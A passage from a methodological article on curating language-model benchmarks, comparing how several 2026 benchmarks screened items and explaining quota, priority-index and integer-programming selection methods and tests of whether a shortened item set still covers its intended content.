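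Even the order of the steps is uncertain. The paper lists the content audit after the Stage 2 refit. If the auditors deleted items then, the Stage 2 figures describe a slightly different set from the released one. The audit probably came before the refit, but the description allows either order. The published figures support the claim that the retained items fit the statistical model, but readers have to trust the paper's account of the audit to accept that those items cover a broad range of content.

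### A literacy benchmark that lost a grade

*The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (Lelièvre, Mackintosh and colleagues, 2026) reports much more about coverage. It tests whether models know the facts about a language that teachers need for early reading lessons, such as how Kiswahili marks plurals. A language model wrote items from curriculum documents and schoolbooks, and each item belongs to one of nine linguistic domains and one of seven grade levels.

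Ten models then answered the items. A script deleted every item that all ten got right and selected from the rest, favouring discriminating items while trying to keep the domains and grades balanced. Items that no model got right could stay but were flagged for the expert reviewer.

| | Kiswahili | English |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate pool | 307 | 377 |
| Items with usable responses from all ten models | 298 | 370 |
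| Deleted because all ten models passed | 85 | 217 |
| Left to choose from | 213 | 153 |
| Selected by the script | 150 | 140 |
| Left after expert review | 135 | 137 |

The script's step for balancing coverage ran only after it had deleted the items that every model passed. In English, this left 153 items for 140 places, so there was little room to balance coverage. The share of items that remained ranged from 16% in one domain to 72% in another.

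In Kiswahili, most domains and grades lost between 40% and 60% of their items. The two exceptions had few items to begin with. Pragmatics and discourse, which includes how a text refers back to people already mentioned, lost 80%. The pre-primary level lost all its items, which matters because the benchmark is about the foundations of literacy. The expert reviewers could accept, edit or reject the items they received, but none of these choices would restore a deleted level.

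Readers can see these losses because Lelièvre and colleagues published the Kiswahili and English grids from before and after selection. They also decline to interpret accuracy in single cells, which is sensible because 135 items across 63 cells average about two per cell.

Their two statistical checks are less informative than they look. The selected items rank the ten panel models in the same order as the full pool. But deleting an item that every model passed can't change the order, and in English the script removed only 13 other items with usable responses.

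For the other check, they repeated the selection 45 times, leaving out a different pair of models each time. On average, the English items were chosen again in 90% of the runs. This is almost no evidence of stability, because a random choice of 140 items from 153 would pick each item about 92% of the time. The 89% for Kiswahili is better evidence, because random choice would give only about 70%.

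The expert review shows why people should still read the items that pass the statistical screen. The first Kiswahili reviewer rejected 12 of the 150 items, mostly because they repeated a linguistic feature that another item covered. A language model had grouped duplicates before the screen but missed these repeats.

The screen didn't prevent very high scores either. The best models later answered 136 of the 137 English items correctly. An item could survive if only the weakest panel model failed it, and one panel model, Ministral 3 8B, scored 42% on the final English set. Many items therefore probably separate weak models from the rest. Such items are useful in a benchmark meant partly for choosing small models that run on a phone, but they don't help much in comparing the strongest models.

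### Flagged items and later additions in WirelessBench

Tong, Liu and colleagues (2026) built *WirelessBench*, a benchmark for AI agents that manage mobile networks. They also used a panel of ten models and published their cut-offs.

| Statistic | Flag the item if below |
|---|---|
| Item-rest correlation | 0.15 |
| Pass rate of the best 30% of models minus that of the worst 30% | 0.30 |
| Average correlation with the other items | 0.10 |

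With ten models, these numbers are less precise than they look. The best and worst 30% are three models each, so the difference in pass rates can change only in steps of a third. A cut-off of 0.30 therefore requires the best three to have at least one more pass in total than the worst three. With so few models, about a third of worthless items would exceed a correlation of 0.15 by chance. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that their panel is far too small for ordinary psychometrics and treat the statistics as rough guides.

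They didn't delete items automatically for failing a cut-off. A reasoning model examined each flagged item together with the reference answer and some of the wrong responses, and sorted it into one of four groups:

- The reference answer was wrong, and the model corrected it.
- The reference answer was right, and the item was simply hard.
- The question lacked information or was ambiguous.
- The item was unsuitable, for example because it required no calculation.

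Items in the first two groups returned to the pool, and human reviewers made the final decision. Items that no panel model passed went straight to this diagnosis. Using weak statistics to prompt a review is better than using them to delete items automatically, because reviewers can keep a sound item on a rare topic despite its low correlation. Cleaning removed only 48 of the 936 original problems.

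Items that all ten models passed were exempt from the cut-offs and stayed in the pool as "anchor data". In human testing, anchor items usually link the scores of two versions of a test. An item that every model passes can't link scores, but it can still show that a later model has lost a basic skill.

The larger problem is that about 74% of the released items never went through the statistical filter. After the screen, Tong and colleagues had language models write variants of the 888 cleaned items, which expanded the set to 3,392. They checked the variants by recalculating the answers, removing items whose text similarity exceeded 0.85 and testing the difficulty on several models. Human annotators judged 96% of the answers correct in a sample of 150 items.

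The expansion also affects repetition and coverage. The textbook-style task grew from 280 items to 1,392, an average of five per cleaned item, partly by changing the numbers in existing problems. Four of the task's nine topics now make up about 85% of it, while error-control coding has about 20 items. Without topic counts for the earlier steps, it is unclear whether this imbalance came from the original problems, the filter or the expansion. Tong and colleagues list diversity checks and stricter duplicate removal as future work.

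### Coverage without a statistical screen in ELBench

Jiang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) started with coverage when they built the general-capability module, one of four in *ELBench*, a benchmark for models used in education. They sampled from public benchmarks to balance subjects, question types and difficulty levels. Experts then removed unclear items and duplicates and verified the reference answers, leaving 894 items. This order guarantees a broad sample at the start, but the expert review can still unbalance it, and the published counts are by source rather than by subject.

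For other parts of the benchmark, language models expanded a small set of expert-written items, and experts reviewed the results. Jiang and colleagues do not describe using item statistics to screen items in either process.

The drawback is visible in a task that asks a model to choose the best response to a classroom situation. All ten tested models answered 140 of its 500 items correctly and another 87 incorrectly, so about 45% of the items don't distinguish between these models.

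Deleting such items would have made the task more efficient but removed its most interesting result. On 53 of the 87 items that no model passed, all ten models chose the same wrong option. Jiang and colleagues argue that models prefer a gentle or elaborate reply to the one that best serves the stated goal. In one item meant to teach responsibility, the reference answer tells pupils that it is wrong to stand by while a classmate is bullied. All ten models chose a softer reply about seeing the other person's perspective.

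Some of the reference answers may also be wrong. Each item has a single expert answer, and teachers might reasonably disagree about the best way to respond to bullying. A second group of teachers could answer the 87 items without seeing the reference answers. If they agreed with the reference answers, the shared error would be a real finding about the models, but if they agreed with the models, the builders should correct the reference answers.

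ELBench also shows that balanced item counts don't guarantee a balanced score. The overall score is the plain average of the four module scores. The practical teaching module has 45 items and another module has 1,000, so each teaching item counts about 22 times as much toward the total as an item in the larger module.

### What a curation report should publish

The four papers differ greatly in how much of their selection a reader can check.

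| Information | Lin and colleagues | Lelièvre and colleagues | Tong and colleagues | Jiang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the pool before selection | no | yes | yes | no |
| Models in the screening panel | no | all ten named | some named | no screen |
| Screening rules | criteria, but no seed limit | yes, with open code | yes, with cut-offs | no screen |
| Coverage before and after selection | no | yes | after only | after only |
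| Rule for duplicates | no threshold | items that test the same fact | text similarity above 0.85 | no threshold |

A useful curation report would contain the following:

- The number of items after every step, with a reason for each group of deletions. Items added after the screen need their own line.
- A coverage table with the blueprint's targets and the counts in the pool, after the screen and in the retained set. It should include families that ended with no items.
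- The models in the panel, the number of runs per model and the decoding settings. Runs and models need separate counts.
- Every cut-off and duplicate threshold, and whether the builders set it before seeing the results.
- Which responses the builders used to select items and which they used to check the selection.
- The weight of each family in the final score.

A log with one row per candidate, including deleted ones, can supply most of this. These entries for the honesty pool are invented.

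| Item | Task family | Setting | Item-rest correlation | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H012 | Admitting a mistake | office | 0.48 | Deleted because it repeats H031, which has clearer wording |
| H031 | Admitting a mistake | office | 0.45 | Kept |
| H090 | Correcting a user's false belief | hospital | −0.31 | Deleted because the reference answer is wrong |
| H174 | Refusing to help deceive someone else | bank | 0.09 | Flagged, then restored because two raters found it sound and the family is short of items |

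Builders often keep items private so that models can't train on them. Lelièvre and colleagues, for example, released only 20 items per language and offer the rest to researchers on request. A log like this can omit the text of the items and still show their labels, their statistics and the decisions made about them. If the builders also publish the response matrix, a reader who disagrees with restoring H174 can remove it and recalculate the scores.

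## Selecting for precision and coverage together

If builders screen a pool of items by their statistics before auditing its content coverage, the auditors can only choose from the items that remain. Builders can instead apply both criteria at once by looking for the most informative set of items that satisfies the blueprint. Designers of human tests have had computer methods for this since the 1980s but have been slow to use them. Van der Linden (2005), in *Linear Models for Optimal Test Design*, complained that the testing industry mostly used its theory to weed out bad items afterwards, rather than to design good tests.

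### Quotas for each cell

The simplest method is to set a quota for each cell of the blueprint. The curator takes the most informative items in each cell until its quota is full. If the quotas are minimums, the curator fills them first and then gives the remaining places to the most informative items left, whatever their cell.

Suppose a pool has ten items in three task families, and the curator will keep six.

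| Family | Information of each item |
|---|---|
| A | 1.0, 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6, 0.5 |
| B | 0.4, 0.3 |
| C | 0.35, 0.25 |

As before, the standard error is one over the square root of the total information.

| Rule | Items from A, B and C | Total information | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free choice | 6, 0, 0 | 4.50 | 0.47 |
| At least one from each family | 4, 1, 1 | 4.15 | 0.49 |
| At least two from each family | 2, 2, 2 | 3.20 | 0.56 |

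Requiring one item from each family reduces information by only 0.35, because it replaces the two weakest items in A with the best items in B and C. Requiring a second item from each reduces it by 0.95, nearly three times as much, because the items removed are stronger and their replacements are weaker.

The curator can also make the benchmark longer. Adding the next two items from A to the last set gives eight items with a total information of 4.7, which is more than free choice achieves with six. Two more items add very little to the cost of running the benchmark if they are short questions, but they may add a lot if each is a long task for an AI agent.

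### The priority index

Quotas are harder to fill when each item counts toward several at once, such as quotas for family, role and level of stakes. Cheng and Chang proposed a rule for selecting items in this situation in *The maximum priority index method for severely constrained item selection* (2009). They designed it for adaptive tests, where each new item depends on the answers so far, but it also works for a fixed benchmark.

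The rule multiplies an item's information by the unfilled share of every quota that the item would help to fill. Born and Frey (2017), in *Heuristic Constraint Management Methods in Multidimensional Adaptive Testing*, write it as

PI_i = I_i × ∏_k (w_k f_k)^(c_ik), where f_k = (b_k − x_k)/b_k

- PI_i is the priority of item i, and I_i is its information.
- ∏_k means that the terms for all the quotas, numbered by k, are multiplied together.
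- b_k is the number of items that quota k requires, and x_k is the number already chosen.
- f_k is the unfilled share of the quota, which falls from 1 to 0 as the quota fills.
- w_k is a weight for the importance of quota k.
- c_ik is 1 if item i counts toward quota k and 0 if it doesn't. Anything to the power of 0 is 1, so quotas that don't concern an item leave its priority unchanged.

The curator picks the item with the highest priority, updates the quotas and repeats. With a quota of two items for each family and all weights at 1, the items in the ten-item pool have the following priorities.

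| Step | Best item left in A | Best item left in B | Best item left in C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.35 | A |
| 2 | 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.35 | A |
| 3 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.35 | B |
| 4 | 0 | 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 | 0.35 | C |
| 5 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125 | B |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 0.125 | C |

The result is the same set that simple quotas gave. This always happens when the quotas add up to the length of the benchmark and don't overlap, because the index then affects only the order in which items enter. The index is useful when quotas overlap, but it can also go wrong in that case. In one example, the blueprint requires two of four items from the invented honesty pool, with one from each family and one at each level of stakes.

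| Item | Family | Stakes | Information |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | Admitting a mistake | high | 1.0 |
| Q | Admitting a mistake | low | 0.8 |
| R | Disclosing a conflict of interest | high | 0.7 |
| S | Disclosing a conflict of interest | low | 0.1 |

The index selects P first. This fills the quotas for P's family and for high stakes, so only S still has a priority above zero. Selecting S brings the total to 1.1, whereas Q and R would have met the same blueprint with a total of 1.5. If the pool didn't contain S, every remaining priority would be zero after the first choice, and the selection would stop one item short. Born and Frey mention a modified index that avoids this problem, but no rule that picks one item at a time can guarantee the best set.

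In Cheng and Chang's simulations, the index broke fewer constraints than weighted deviation modelling, an older method, and was equally precise. Its main attraction is that a curator can calculate it in a spreadsheet.

### Integer programming

Integer programming considers the whole set at once. Each item i gets a variable x_i, which is 1 if the curator keeps the item and 0 otherwise. A program called a solver then finds the values that

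maximise Σ_i I_i x_i

subject to

- Σ_i x_i = n
- L_c ≤ Σ_(i in c) x_i ≤ U_c for every cell c
- x_i + x_j ≤ 1 for every pair of near-duplicates i and j

Here n is the number of items to keep, and L_c and U_c are the minimum and maximum number to keep from cell c. The sum in the second line runs over the items in cell c. The third line allows at most one item from each near-duplicate pair.

The ban on duplicates also corrects the objective, which would otherwise count a copy's information in full. Suppose the two best items in A, with information of 1.0 and 0.9, are copies of each other. Under free choice, the computed total would still be 4.5, but the true total would be about 3.6 if the copy adds nothing. With the ban, the solver would replace the copy with the best item from B, and the true total would be 4.0.

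Banning pairs of near-duplicates also handles chains of them, since the solver can keep the items at both ends. In *Achievement test construction using 0-1 linear programming*, Adema, Boekkooi-Timminga and van der Linden (1991) wrote a similar constraint for whole groups, allowing at most one item from each, to deal with items that give away the answers to others. They also showed how to force items to enter together. A safety benchmark could require x_i = x_j so that a harmful request and its harmless lookalike are selected or dropped together.

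So far, I_i has been the item's information at a single trait level, which favours items of similar difficulty. To avoid this, the curator can pick several trait levels and have the solver maximise the lowest total information among them, as Adema and colleagues describe. If some levels matter more, the curator can request more information there. One suggested way to find out which levels matter more was to give the test's designer 100 chips to distribute along the ability scale.

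Adema and colleagues tried this on a simulated bank of 600 English items. The 40-item test needed 14 vocabulary, 16 grammar and 10 reading items. Exactly 16 items had to be multiple choice, the whole test had to fit into 25 minutes, and at most one item could come from a group of ten on the same topic. Their program took 26.5 seconds on a computer of the time to find a set whose information was within 0.5% of the theoretical maximum. Stopping there is reasonable because the information values are only estimates.

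Modern blueprints are more detailed. *Methodological aspects of the highly adaptive testing design for PISA* (Fink, König and Frey, 2024) describes a design for the OECD's international tests of 15-year-olds. Its 24-item mathematics test must have seven to nine items for each of three cognitive processes and five to seven for each of four content areas, along with other limits. Because the test is adaptive, the solver assembles a complete test before every item, and the student gets the best unused item from it. For a fixed benchmark, the solver needs to run only once. Fink and colleagues published their code and name suitable free solvers.

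A solver also reveals gaps in the pool. If the blueprint requires six items on refusing to deceive someone else and the pool has only one, the solver finds no set that satisfies the constraints. The solver should therefore start from the full pool, minus items that reviewers have found faulty, rather than from the items that passed a statistical screen.

Test developers worried at first that automated test assembly would take control away from them, according to Ronald Hambleton's foreword to van der Linden's book. They later found that committees could treat the computer's selection as a first draft and revise it. The same process suits benchmarks well, since reviewers will notice problems that nobody wrote a constraint to prevent.

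### When families measure different traits

In the six-item example, items from B and C count only for the information they give about a trait common to all three families. This is correct if the families share one trait. Adema and colleagues say that content constraints are then irrelevant to measurement accuracy and serve only the test designers' wishes.

But if B and C measure something else, the example overstates the loss. Suppose each family has its own trait, with a standard deviation of 1 across models, and the builders want to estimate the average of the three traits. The information values stay the same, but each now refers to the trait of the item's own family. The table gives the approximate standard error of the average for different correlations between the traits.

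| Correlation between traits | Free choice (6, 0, 0) | One from each (4, 1, 1) | Two from each (2, 2, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.49 | 0.43 | 0.42 |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| 0.9 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.49 |
| 1 | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.49 |

(The last row is lower than the earlier figures because this calculation also uses the spread of the traits across models. Only comparisons within a row are meaningful.)

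When the traits are unrelated, free choice is the worst of the three rules because it measures A well but B and C poorly. Even at a correlation of 0.9, taking one item from each family beats free choice. Free choice does better only when the traits are almost identical, and then by very little. Taking one item from each family is therefore a safe rule for a curator who doesn't know how closely the traits are related.

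Real benchmarks fall at both ends of this table. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that refusal strictness was almost unrelated to truthfulness, while abilities on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench were closely related.

### Similarity limits in a simulated test

Huang and colleagues used simulation to measure how much worse a test performs under one kind of coverage constraint. In their study of text similarity, they had sorted 36 relationship items into four clusters using a language model's similarity ratings. Each simulated test drew 20 of these items adaptively, using a two-phase form of the priority index, with three to ten items required from each cluster. They ran 50 replications with 2,000 simulated examinees each.

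| Selection rule | Root mean square error | Average bias |
|---|---|---|
| Information only | 0.106 | 0.033 |
| Clusters from the language model's ratings | 0.115 | 0.029 |
| Clusters from shared word sequences (BLEU) | 0.113 | 0.033 |
| Clusters from word counts (cosine) | 0.112 | 0.031 |

The language model's clusters raised the error by about 8%, roughly the increase expected from removing three items from a 20-item test. They also reduced the bias, but only by 0.004 on a scale where examinees have a standard deviation of about 1.

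The extra error probably comes mostly from weak items rather than repetition. Two of the four clusters contained only the questionnaire's anxiety items, which discriminated poorly in the one-trait fit. Requiring at least three items from each cluster puts at least six of these weak items in every test. Without that requirement, a test could contain all 17 strong avoidance items and only three weak ones. If the strong items were equally informative, replacing three of them with weak ones would raise the error by about 10%, close to the observed increase.

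The simulation also can't show much benefit from variety. Huang and colleagues don't explain how they generated the responses, but simulations like this usually draw them from the fitted model. Responses to similar items would then be independent once the trait is fixed, so including several such items would do no harm. And since the study scores only one trait, it gives no credit for measuring anxiety.

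### Adaptive and shortened benchmarks for language models

In *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) apply adaptive testing to five capability benchmarks. Their method, ATLAS, estimates a model's ability after each answer and picks the next item at random from the five most informative ones left. It stops when the estimate's standard error is low enough. At the strictest setting, it needs an average of 41 items from HellaSwag's filtered bank of 5,600.

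Li and colleagues argue that shortened benchmarks need explicit content balancing because they may otherwise overemphasise narrow skills. They say ATLAS naturally supports this, citing Cheng and Chang's index, but the published algorithm has no content constraint. They compare ATLAS with random samples and two kinds of fixed subset, but not with a content-balanced version of itself. Their claim is plausible, since multiplying item information by a priority index would be a small change to the code. It remains unknown how many more items the balanced version would need or how much precision it would lose.

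The paper reports that any two models' tests share only 11% to 24% of their items on average, and suggests that this promotes content coverage. But low overlap doesn't imply better coverage, because two models could receive entirely different sets of 40 items that all pose the same kind of problem.

The tests may also use only a small part of the item bank. For HellaSwag, the paper reports that an item appears in 3.9% of tests on average. But if each test has 41 of the 5,600 items, the average over the whole bank must be 0.7%. The reported figure makes sense if it leaves out items that no model received, in which case all the tests together used only about 1,060 items.

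ATLAS uses a separate test for each MMLU subject. This guarantees coverage of the subjects, but not of the topics within them.

Selecting prompts for precision can leave most of a benchmark's content untested. In *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026) applied adaptive selection to AIR-Bench 2024, a set of 5,694 harmful prompts in 314 risk categories. They reproduced the full ranking of models with a correlation above 0.90 while using up to 99.9% fewer prompts. At the largest reduction, each model answers about six prompts, which cover at most six categories if each prompt belongs to only one. Such a test may rank models well by their overall tendency to respond safely, but it can't show which risks a particular model handles badly.

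One of their methods for building a fixed subset uses a form of quota. It divides the items into four levels of difficulty and takes one item from each level in turn. The same procedure would work with risk categories, although covering all 314 would take at least 314 prompts. That would still be about 94% fewer prompts than in the full benchmark.

### Setting the weights

A strict minimum implies that coverage is worth any loss of information. Builders who find that too rigid can put a price on it instead. Suppose the target in the six-item example is two items from each family, and the solver maximises

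Σ_i I_i x_i − λs

where s is the number of target places left empty and λ (lambda) is the amount of information that the builders would give up to fill one of them.

| λ | Items from A, B and C | Total information | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 0.10 | 6, 0, 0 | 4.50 | 0.47 |
| 0.10 to 0.25 | 5, 1, 0 | 4.40 | 0.48 |
| 0.25 to 0.40 | 4, 1, 1 | 4.15 | 0.49 |
| 0.40 to 0.55 | 3, 2, 1 | 3.75 | 0.52 |
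| above 0.55 | 2, 2, 2 | 3.20 | 0.56 |

Every row is the best possible set for some value of λ, and nothing in the response matrix favours one row over another. The choice depends on how much the builders value a precise ranking relative to evidence about B and C. A leaderboard for similar models might justify a low λ, while a safety benchmark in which C covers help with weapons would need a high λ or a strict minimum.

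The weights w_k in the priority index set the importance of one quota relative to another, and Born and Frey note that nobody has proposed a way to use the index to trade content against information. The weighted penalty model, which they also tested, has separate weights for content and information. They recommend the index for a small or moderate number of constraints and the penalty model for many.

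When good data exist, it is worth choosing the weights that best predict some outcome outside the benchmark, such as the number of user complaints. This still requires judgement, because someone must choose the outcome. The number of complaints, for example, would give little weight to a rare failure that does great harm.

Benchmark builders can ask several experts, before anyone sees the item statistics, to distribute 100 points among the families according to how much a failure in each would matter. The builders can then turn the average into quotas and publish the individual answers. They should also repeat the selection with a few other sets of weights. If the ranking of models hardly changes, the experts' disagreements don't matter when the benchmark is used to rank models.

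Quotas determine how many items each family has but not how much each family affects the score. A 2PL trait estimate weights each response by the item's discrimination. If every item in the 2, 2, 2 set is at its most informative trait level, family A carries 46% of the weight, B 28% and C 26%. Builders who want the families to count equally should score each family separately and average the results.

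### Required cells with only weak items

Sometimes every item in a required cell is weak. *Assembling a computerized adaptive testing item pool* describes this as the typical result of item writing in human testing, with content and information correlated across the pool. The selection algorithm may then have to accept less informative items or break the content rules.

Before replacing the items, the curator should find out why they look weak. Their reference answers may be wrong, or the items may be too easy or too hard for the models in the panel. If their information was estimated from a fit to the whole pool, refitting the family on its own may solve the problem, provided the family has enough items.

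If the items are still weak, the builders have three reasonable options.

Writing better items is the best choice for any family that is central to the benchmark's claim. Family C's two items have a total information of 0.6, which gives a score on C alone a standard error of 1.29, larger than the usual spread between models. Reaching a standard error of 0.5 would take 14 items of the present quality but only four with an information of 1.0 each.

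**Reporting the cell separately** suits a family in which a single failure matters, whatever it implies about the general trait. The report should give the number of passes and an interval. If a model passes one of two items, the 95% interval for its true pass rate runs from about 1% to 99%. With seven passes out of 14, the interval is still wide, at 23% to 77%.

When writing new items is too slow or expensive, builders can preserve some coverage by keeping the weak items in the main score and stating the uncertainty. They should publish the standard error for each family as well as for the total, because the total can be precise even when the benchmark barely measures one of the families.

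Whichever option they choose, the builders shouldn't fill the cell's places with stronger items from another family and keep the benchmark's name. If they can't measure the original family at all, they should narrow what they claim the benchmark measures.

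## Testing whether the retained set is still broad

Once builders have chosen the retained set, they usually check whether it gives the same scores or rankings as the full candidate pool. This recovery test requires no new model runs because the response matrix already contains all the answers. It can show that the retained set is a good substitute for the pool, but the result, good or bad, is not evidence about breadth.

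### A high correlation with two families missing

In the invented pool of 60 safety items, a discrimination cut-off kept the 40 on refusing harmful requests (A) but deleted the ten on harmless requests that look harmful (B) and the ten on truthfulness (C). The total on the 40 survivors still correlates 0.93 with the total on all 60:

500.8 / √(601.6 × 484.8) = 0.93

The two numbers under the root are the variances of the totals, and 500.8 is the covariance between the totals. The correlation is high mainly because both totals include the same 40 items. The total on the 40 retained items correlates −0.45 with the total on the 20 deleted items.

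A curator who relies on recovery may even reject the better set. Suppose a second curator keeps ten items from each family. As before, safety means the average of the three traits.

| Retained set | Correlation with the total on all 60 items | Correlation with safety |
|---|---|---|
| All 40 items from A | 0.93 | 0.23 |
| 10 items from each family | 0.57 | 0.87 |

The balanced set fails the recovery test because it corrects the pool's imbalance.

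The test is even easier to pass if the pool is narrow. If the builders had written only the 40 refusal items, a random half of them would correlate 0.98 with the whole, compared with 0.96 for a half of the 60-item pool with the same mix of families.

### What recovery studies have found

In one of the more careful checks of recovery, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues built three 25-item tests, one for each of their safety factors. Together, the tests used under 2% of the suite. In each of 20 random splits, they chose the items using three quarters of the models and predicted full scores for the remaining quarter. They compared each test with random sets that had the same number of items from each benchmark.

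| Factor | Error, chosen items | Error, random items | Rank correlation, chosen items | Rank correlation, random items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | 0.047 | 0.062 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Truthfulness | 0.041 | 0.048 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| Contextual harm | 0.065 | 0.067 | 0.89 | 0.87 |

Selection clearly helped for truthfulness but barely mattered for contextual harm. The advantage also shrank as tests grew. With ten items, adaptive selection had 18% to 34% lower error than random selection on three of the eight benchmarks. With 50 items, random selection did as well or better on five of them.

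In a study of twelve models and 29,309 items, subsets chosen for their information reproduced the full set's ranking of models less well than random subsets did. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Laplace-PSN-IRT*, compared two ways of choosing the most informative items. One used the best single estimate of each item's parameters, while the other averaged the information over plausible values of the item's difficulty. With 1,000 items and abilities re-estimated from the subset, the single-estimate subset put about 83% of the pairs of models in the right order, the averaged one about 95%, and random subsets more than 99%. Across five subset sizes and two scoring methods, the informed subsets beat random ones in only one of 20 comparisons, by 0.001.

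Mandujano Reyes attributes this to the target, the full ranking, which comes from the same fitted model that scores the subsets. That explains why random subsets did so well, but not why the informed ones did much worse. The informed subsets more likely did worse because items with the most information at one ability level are poor at separating models at other levels. The target was also uncertain, because the analysis could confidently separate only two of the 66 pairs of models.

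A Stanford student project, Ramprasath's *How Many Items Do You Really Need?*, found the opposite. It kept the most informative 5% of 565 MMLU items and recovered the ranking of 91 models with a correlation of 0.96, compared with 0.78 for random items. However, the project describes no held-out models, so it probably used the same responses to choose the items and to test them. On BBQ, the social-bias benchmark, even the best 20% of items reached a correlation of only about 0.65. Ramprasath attributes this to the variety of biases in BBQ. If that is right, breadth can make a benchmark hard to shorten, but noisy items would have the same effect.

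In *MINCE*, Das, Patwari and colleagues (2026) asked how many items a subset needs rather than which ones. For seven models, they compared simple random samples with samples balanced by category and samples drawn from clusters of similar text. They drew 100 samples of each kind from three benchmarks. On MMLU, sample accuracy differed from full-benchmark accuracy by an average of 0.85 points with all three methods. On an instruction-following test and a school mathematics test, the average difference was between 1.4 and 1.6 points, and the methods were within 0.2 points of each other.

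This is weak evidence against stratifying by content. The MMLU samples had 1,500 items, enough for about 26 from each of its 57 subjects, so random sampling already came close to the right mix. The text clusters were also barely distinct. Most importantly, the gap in overall accuracy hardly changes when a small family disappears. A random 12-item sample from the 60-item safety pool has about a 9% chance of containing no truthfulness items, and the loss might not show in its total score.

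Spreading items over the range of difficulty worked well in *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (She and Lin, 2026), a study of a data-analysis agent with tens of thousands of monthly users. She and Lin had 574 runs of a 519-question benchmark. They chose items using the first four weeks of runs and tested them on the next three and a half weeks. One method sorted the questions by difficulty, cut the list into equal groups and took the middle question from each. The table shows the average error in percentage points.

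| Method | 100 questions | 200 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.94 | 1.79 |
| Spread over difficulty | 2.65 | 1.40 |
| Clusters of questions with similar past results | 2.46 | 2.12 |
| Clusters of questions with similar item parameters | 2.88 | 2.07 |
| Adaptive, several traits | 1.97 | 1.03 |

Among the fixed subsets, those spread over difficulty did best at 150 questions or more. Adaptive testing with several traits did better, but She and Lin deployed the fixed subsets because they were simpler to run. A spread over difficulty doesn't guarantee a spread over content. She and Lin acknowledge that they didn't test whether a subset would catch a harmful change to the agent. A change that made the agent fail one rare type of question would barely move the overall pass rate.

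Item selection can preserve the ranking of models while distorting their scores. When Dhar and colleagues kept the most informative half of their translated MMLU items under the 2PL, the models' accuracy was about 8 percentage points higher on that half than on the full set, and about 10 points higher for models left out of the fit. Accuracy on the 1PL halves was about 6 points lower than on the full set, because the 1PL favoured items of middling difficulty and most of the items were easy for these models. A builder can correct such a bias with a regression, as Fonseca Rivera and colleagues did. Without a correction, a score of 85% on a selected subset is not a sound estimate of the score on the full benchmark.

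Random selection did well in several of these studies because it tends to keep the pool's mix of content and difficulty. This makes it a good baseline for any selection method, but it also reproduces any imbalance in the pool.

### Tests that can reveal a narrow set

Stronger tests compare the retained set with something other than the pool's total. The simplest is to correlate the models' scores on the retained items with their scores on the discarded ones, separately for each family. The expected correlation depends on the number of items. In the safety pool, where items in the same family correlate at 0.36, five retained and five discarded items should give a correlation of about 0.74, and twenty of each should give 0.92. A much lower figure suggests that selection has favoured one kind of item within the family. If a family has no retained items, the curator can't calculate the correlation,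 but the gap is obvious.

To test breadth, the curator can set aside one family, select items from the others, and use some of the models to fit a formula that predicts the missing family's scores. The curator then checks how well the formula predicts those scores for the remaining models. In the safety pool, the total on A has a correlation of −0.63 with the total on B and zero with the total on C. Scores on C are therefore unpredictable, and a benchmark without C provides no evidence about truthfulness. Scores on B are partly predictable, so B adds less to a ranking of these models than an unrelated family would.

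A's ability to predict B is a poor reason to delete B. Developers want a model that both refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones, although the two traits are usually negatively correlated. If a model scores one standard deviation above average on both, a prediction from A would put it 0.7 standard deviations below average on B, so a benchmark that inferred B from A would miss the improvement developers were trying to make.

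The master's thesis *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) applied this kind of test to held-out benchmark tasks. A statistical model that separated a language model's size from its capabilities predicted performance on those tasks better than one that didn't. Dhar and colleagues' work on the translated benchmarks is similar, with languages in place of families. They chose items in one language and used them to rank held-out models in another. When they chose items with the 1PL, the median correlation with the full ranking was 0.95 in mathematics but 0.88 on the exam questions. With the 2PL, it was 0.96 and 0.78. Good results on one kind of content may therefore not carry over to another.

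One test of breadth is to have a second team write new scenarios from the definition of the behaviour, without seeing the original items or blueprint. The builders then run the same models on both sets and correlate the scores. Measurement error lowers this correlation, so they should divide it by the square root of the product of the sets' reliabilities. If the observed correlation is 0.72 and the reliabilities are 0.9 and 0.8, the corrected value is 0.85.

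A value near 1 suggests that the scores depend little on the first team's particular scenarios. A low value means at least one team has sampled the behaviour narrowly, and comparing the families in the two sets may show which. Agreement is less reassuring if the teams share habits. For example, if both teams write only short English questions, their scores may agree closely without measuring behaviour in long conversations.

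Splitting models by developer or release date tests a subset on new models more strictly than a random split, which puts related models in both the calibration and test sets. She and Lin calibrated subsets on one agent and applied them unchanged to 299 runs from five other families of agents, with different tools and model configurations. With 200 questions, the error was 1.47 points, close to the 1.40 on later runs of the original agent and below the 1.86 for random selection. The advantage over random selection varied between families, but this is good evidence that difficulty estimates can transfer to other agents.

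Other calibrations have transferred less well. Das and colleagues tested tinyBenchmarks, a published set of 100 items per benchmark with a scoring formula calibrated on about 300 models. On MMLU, its estimates for their seven models were off by 5.3 points on average and by 17 points in the worst case. A random sample of 100 questions would be off by just under 4 points on average.

They also report that one of their random subsets missed the full benchmark score by 8.2 points for a compressed small model on instruction following, which they attribute to an interaction between the compression and the task. But that subset wasn't fitted to particular models, and a random sample of its size should typically miss by about 2 points for any model. It would be worth repeating both runs to rule out a difference in settings before blaming the compression.

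The most relevant test is whether benchmark scores predict behaviour in use, such as the rate of confirmed complaints or the results of a field trial. If scores predict this behaviour within each family, this directly supports the builders' claim. If they don't, the retained set may be too narrow, or conditions of use may differ from those in the items. Builders can separate these explanations by checking whether the full pool predicts any better.

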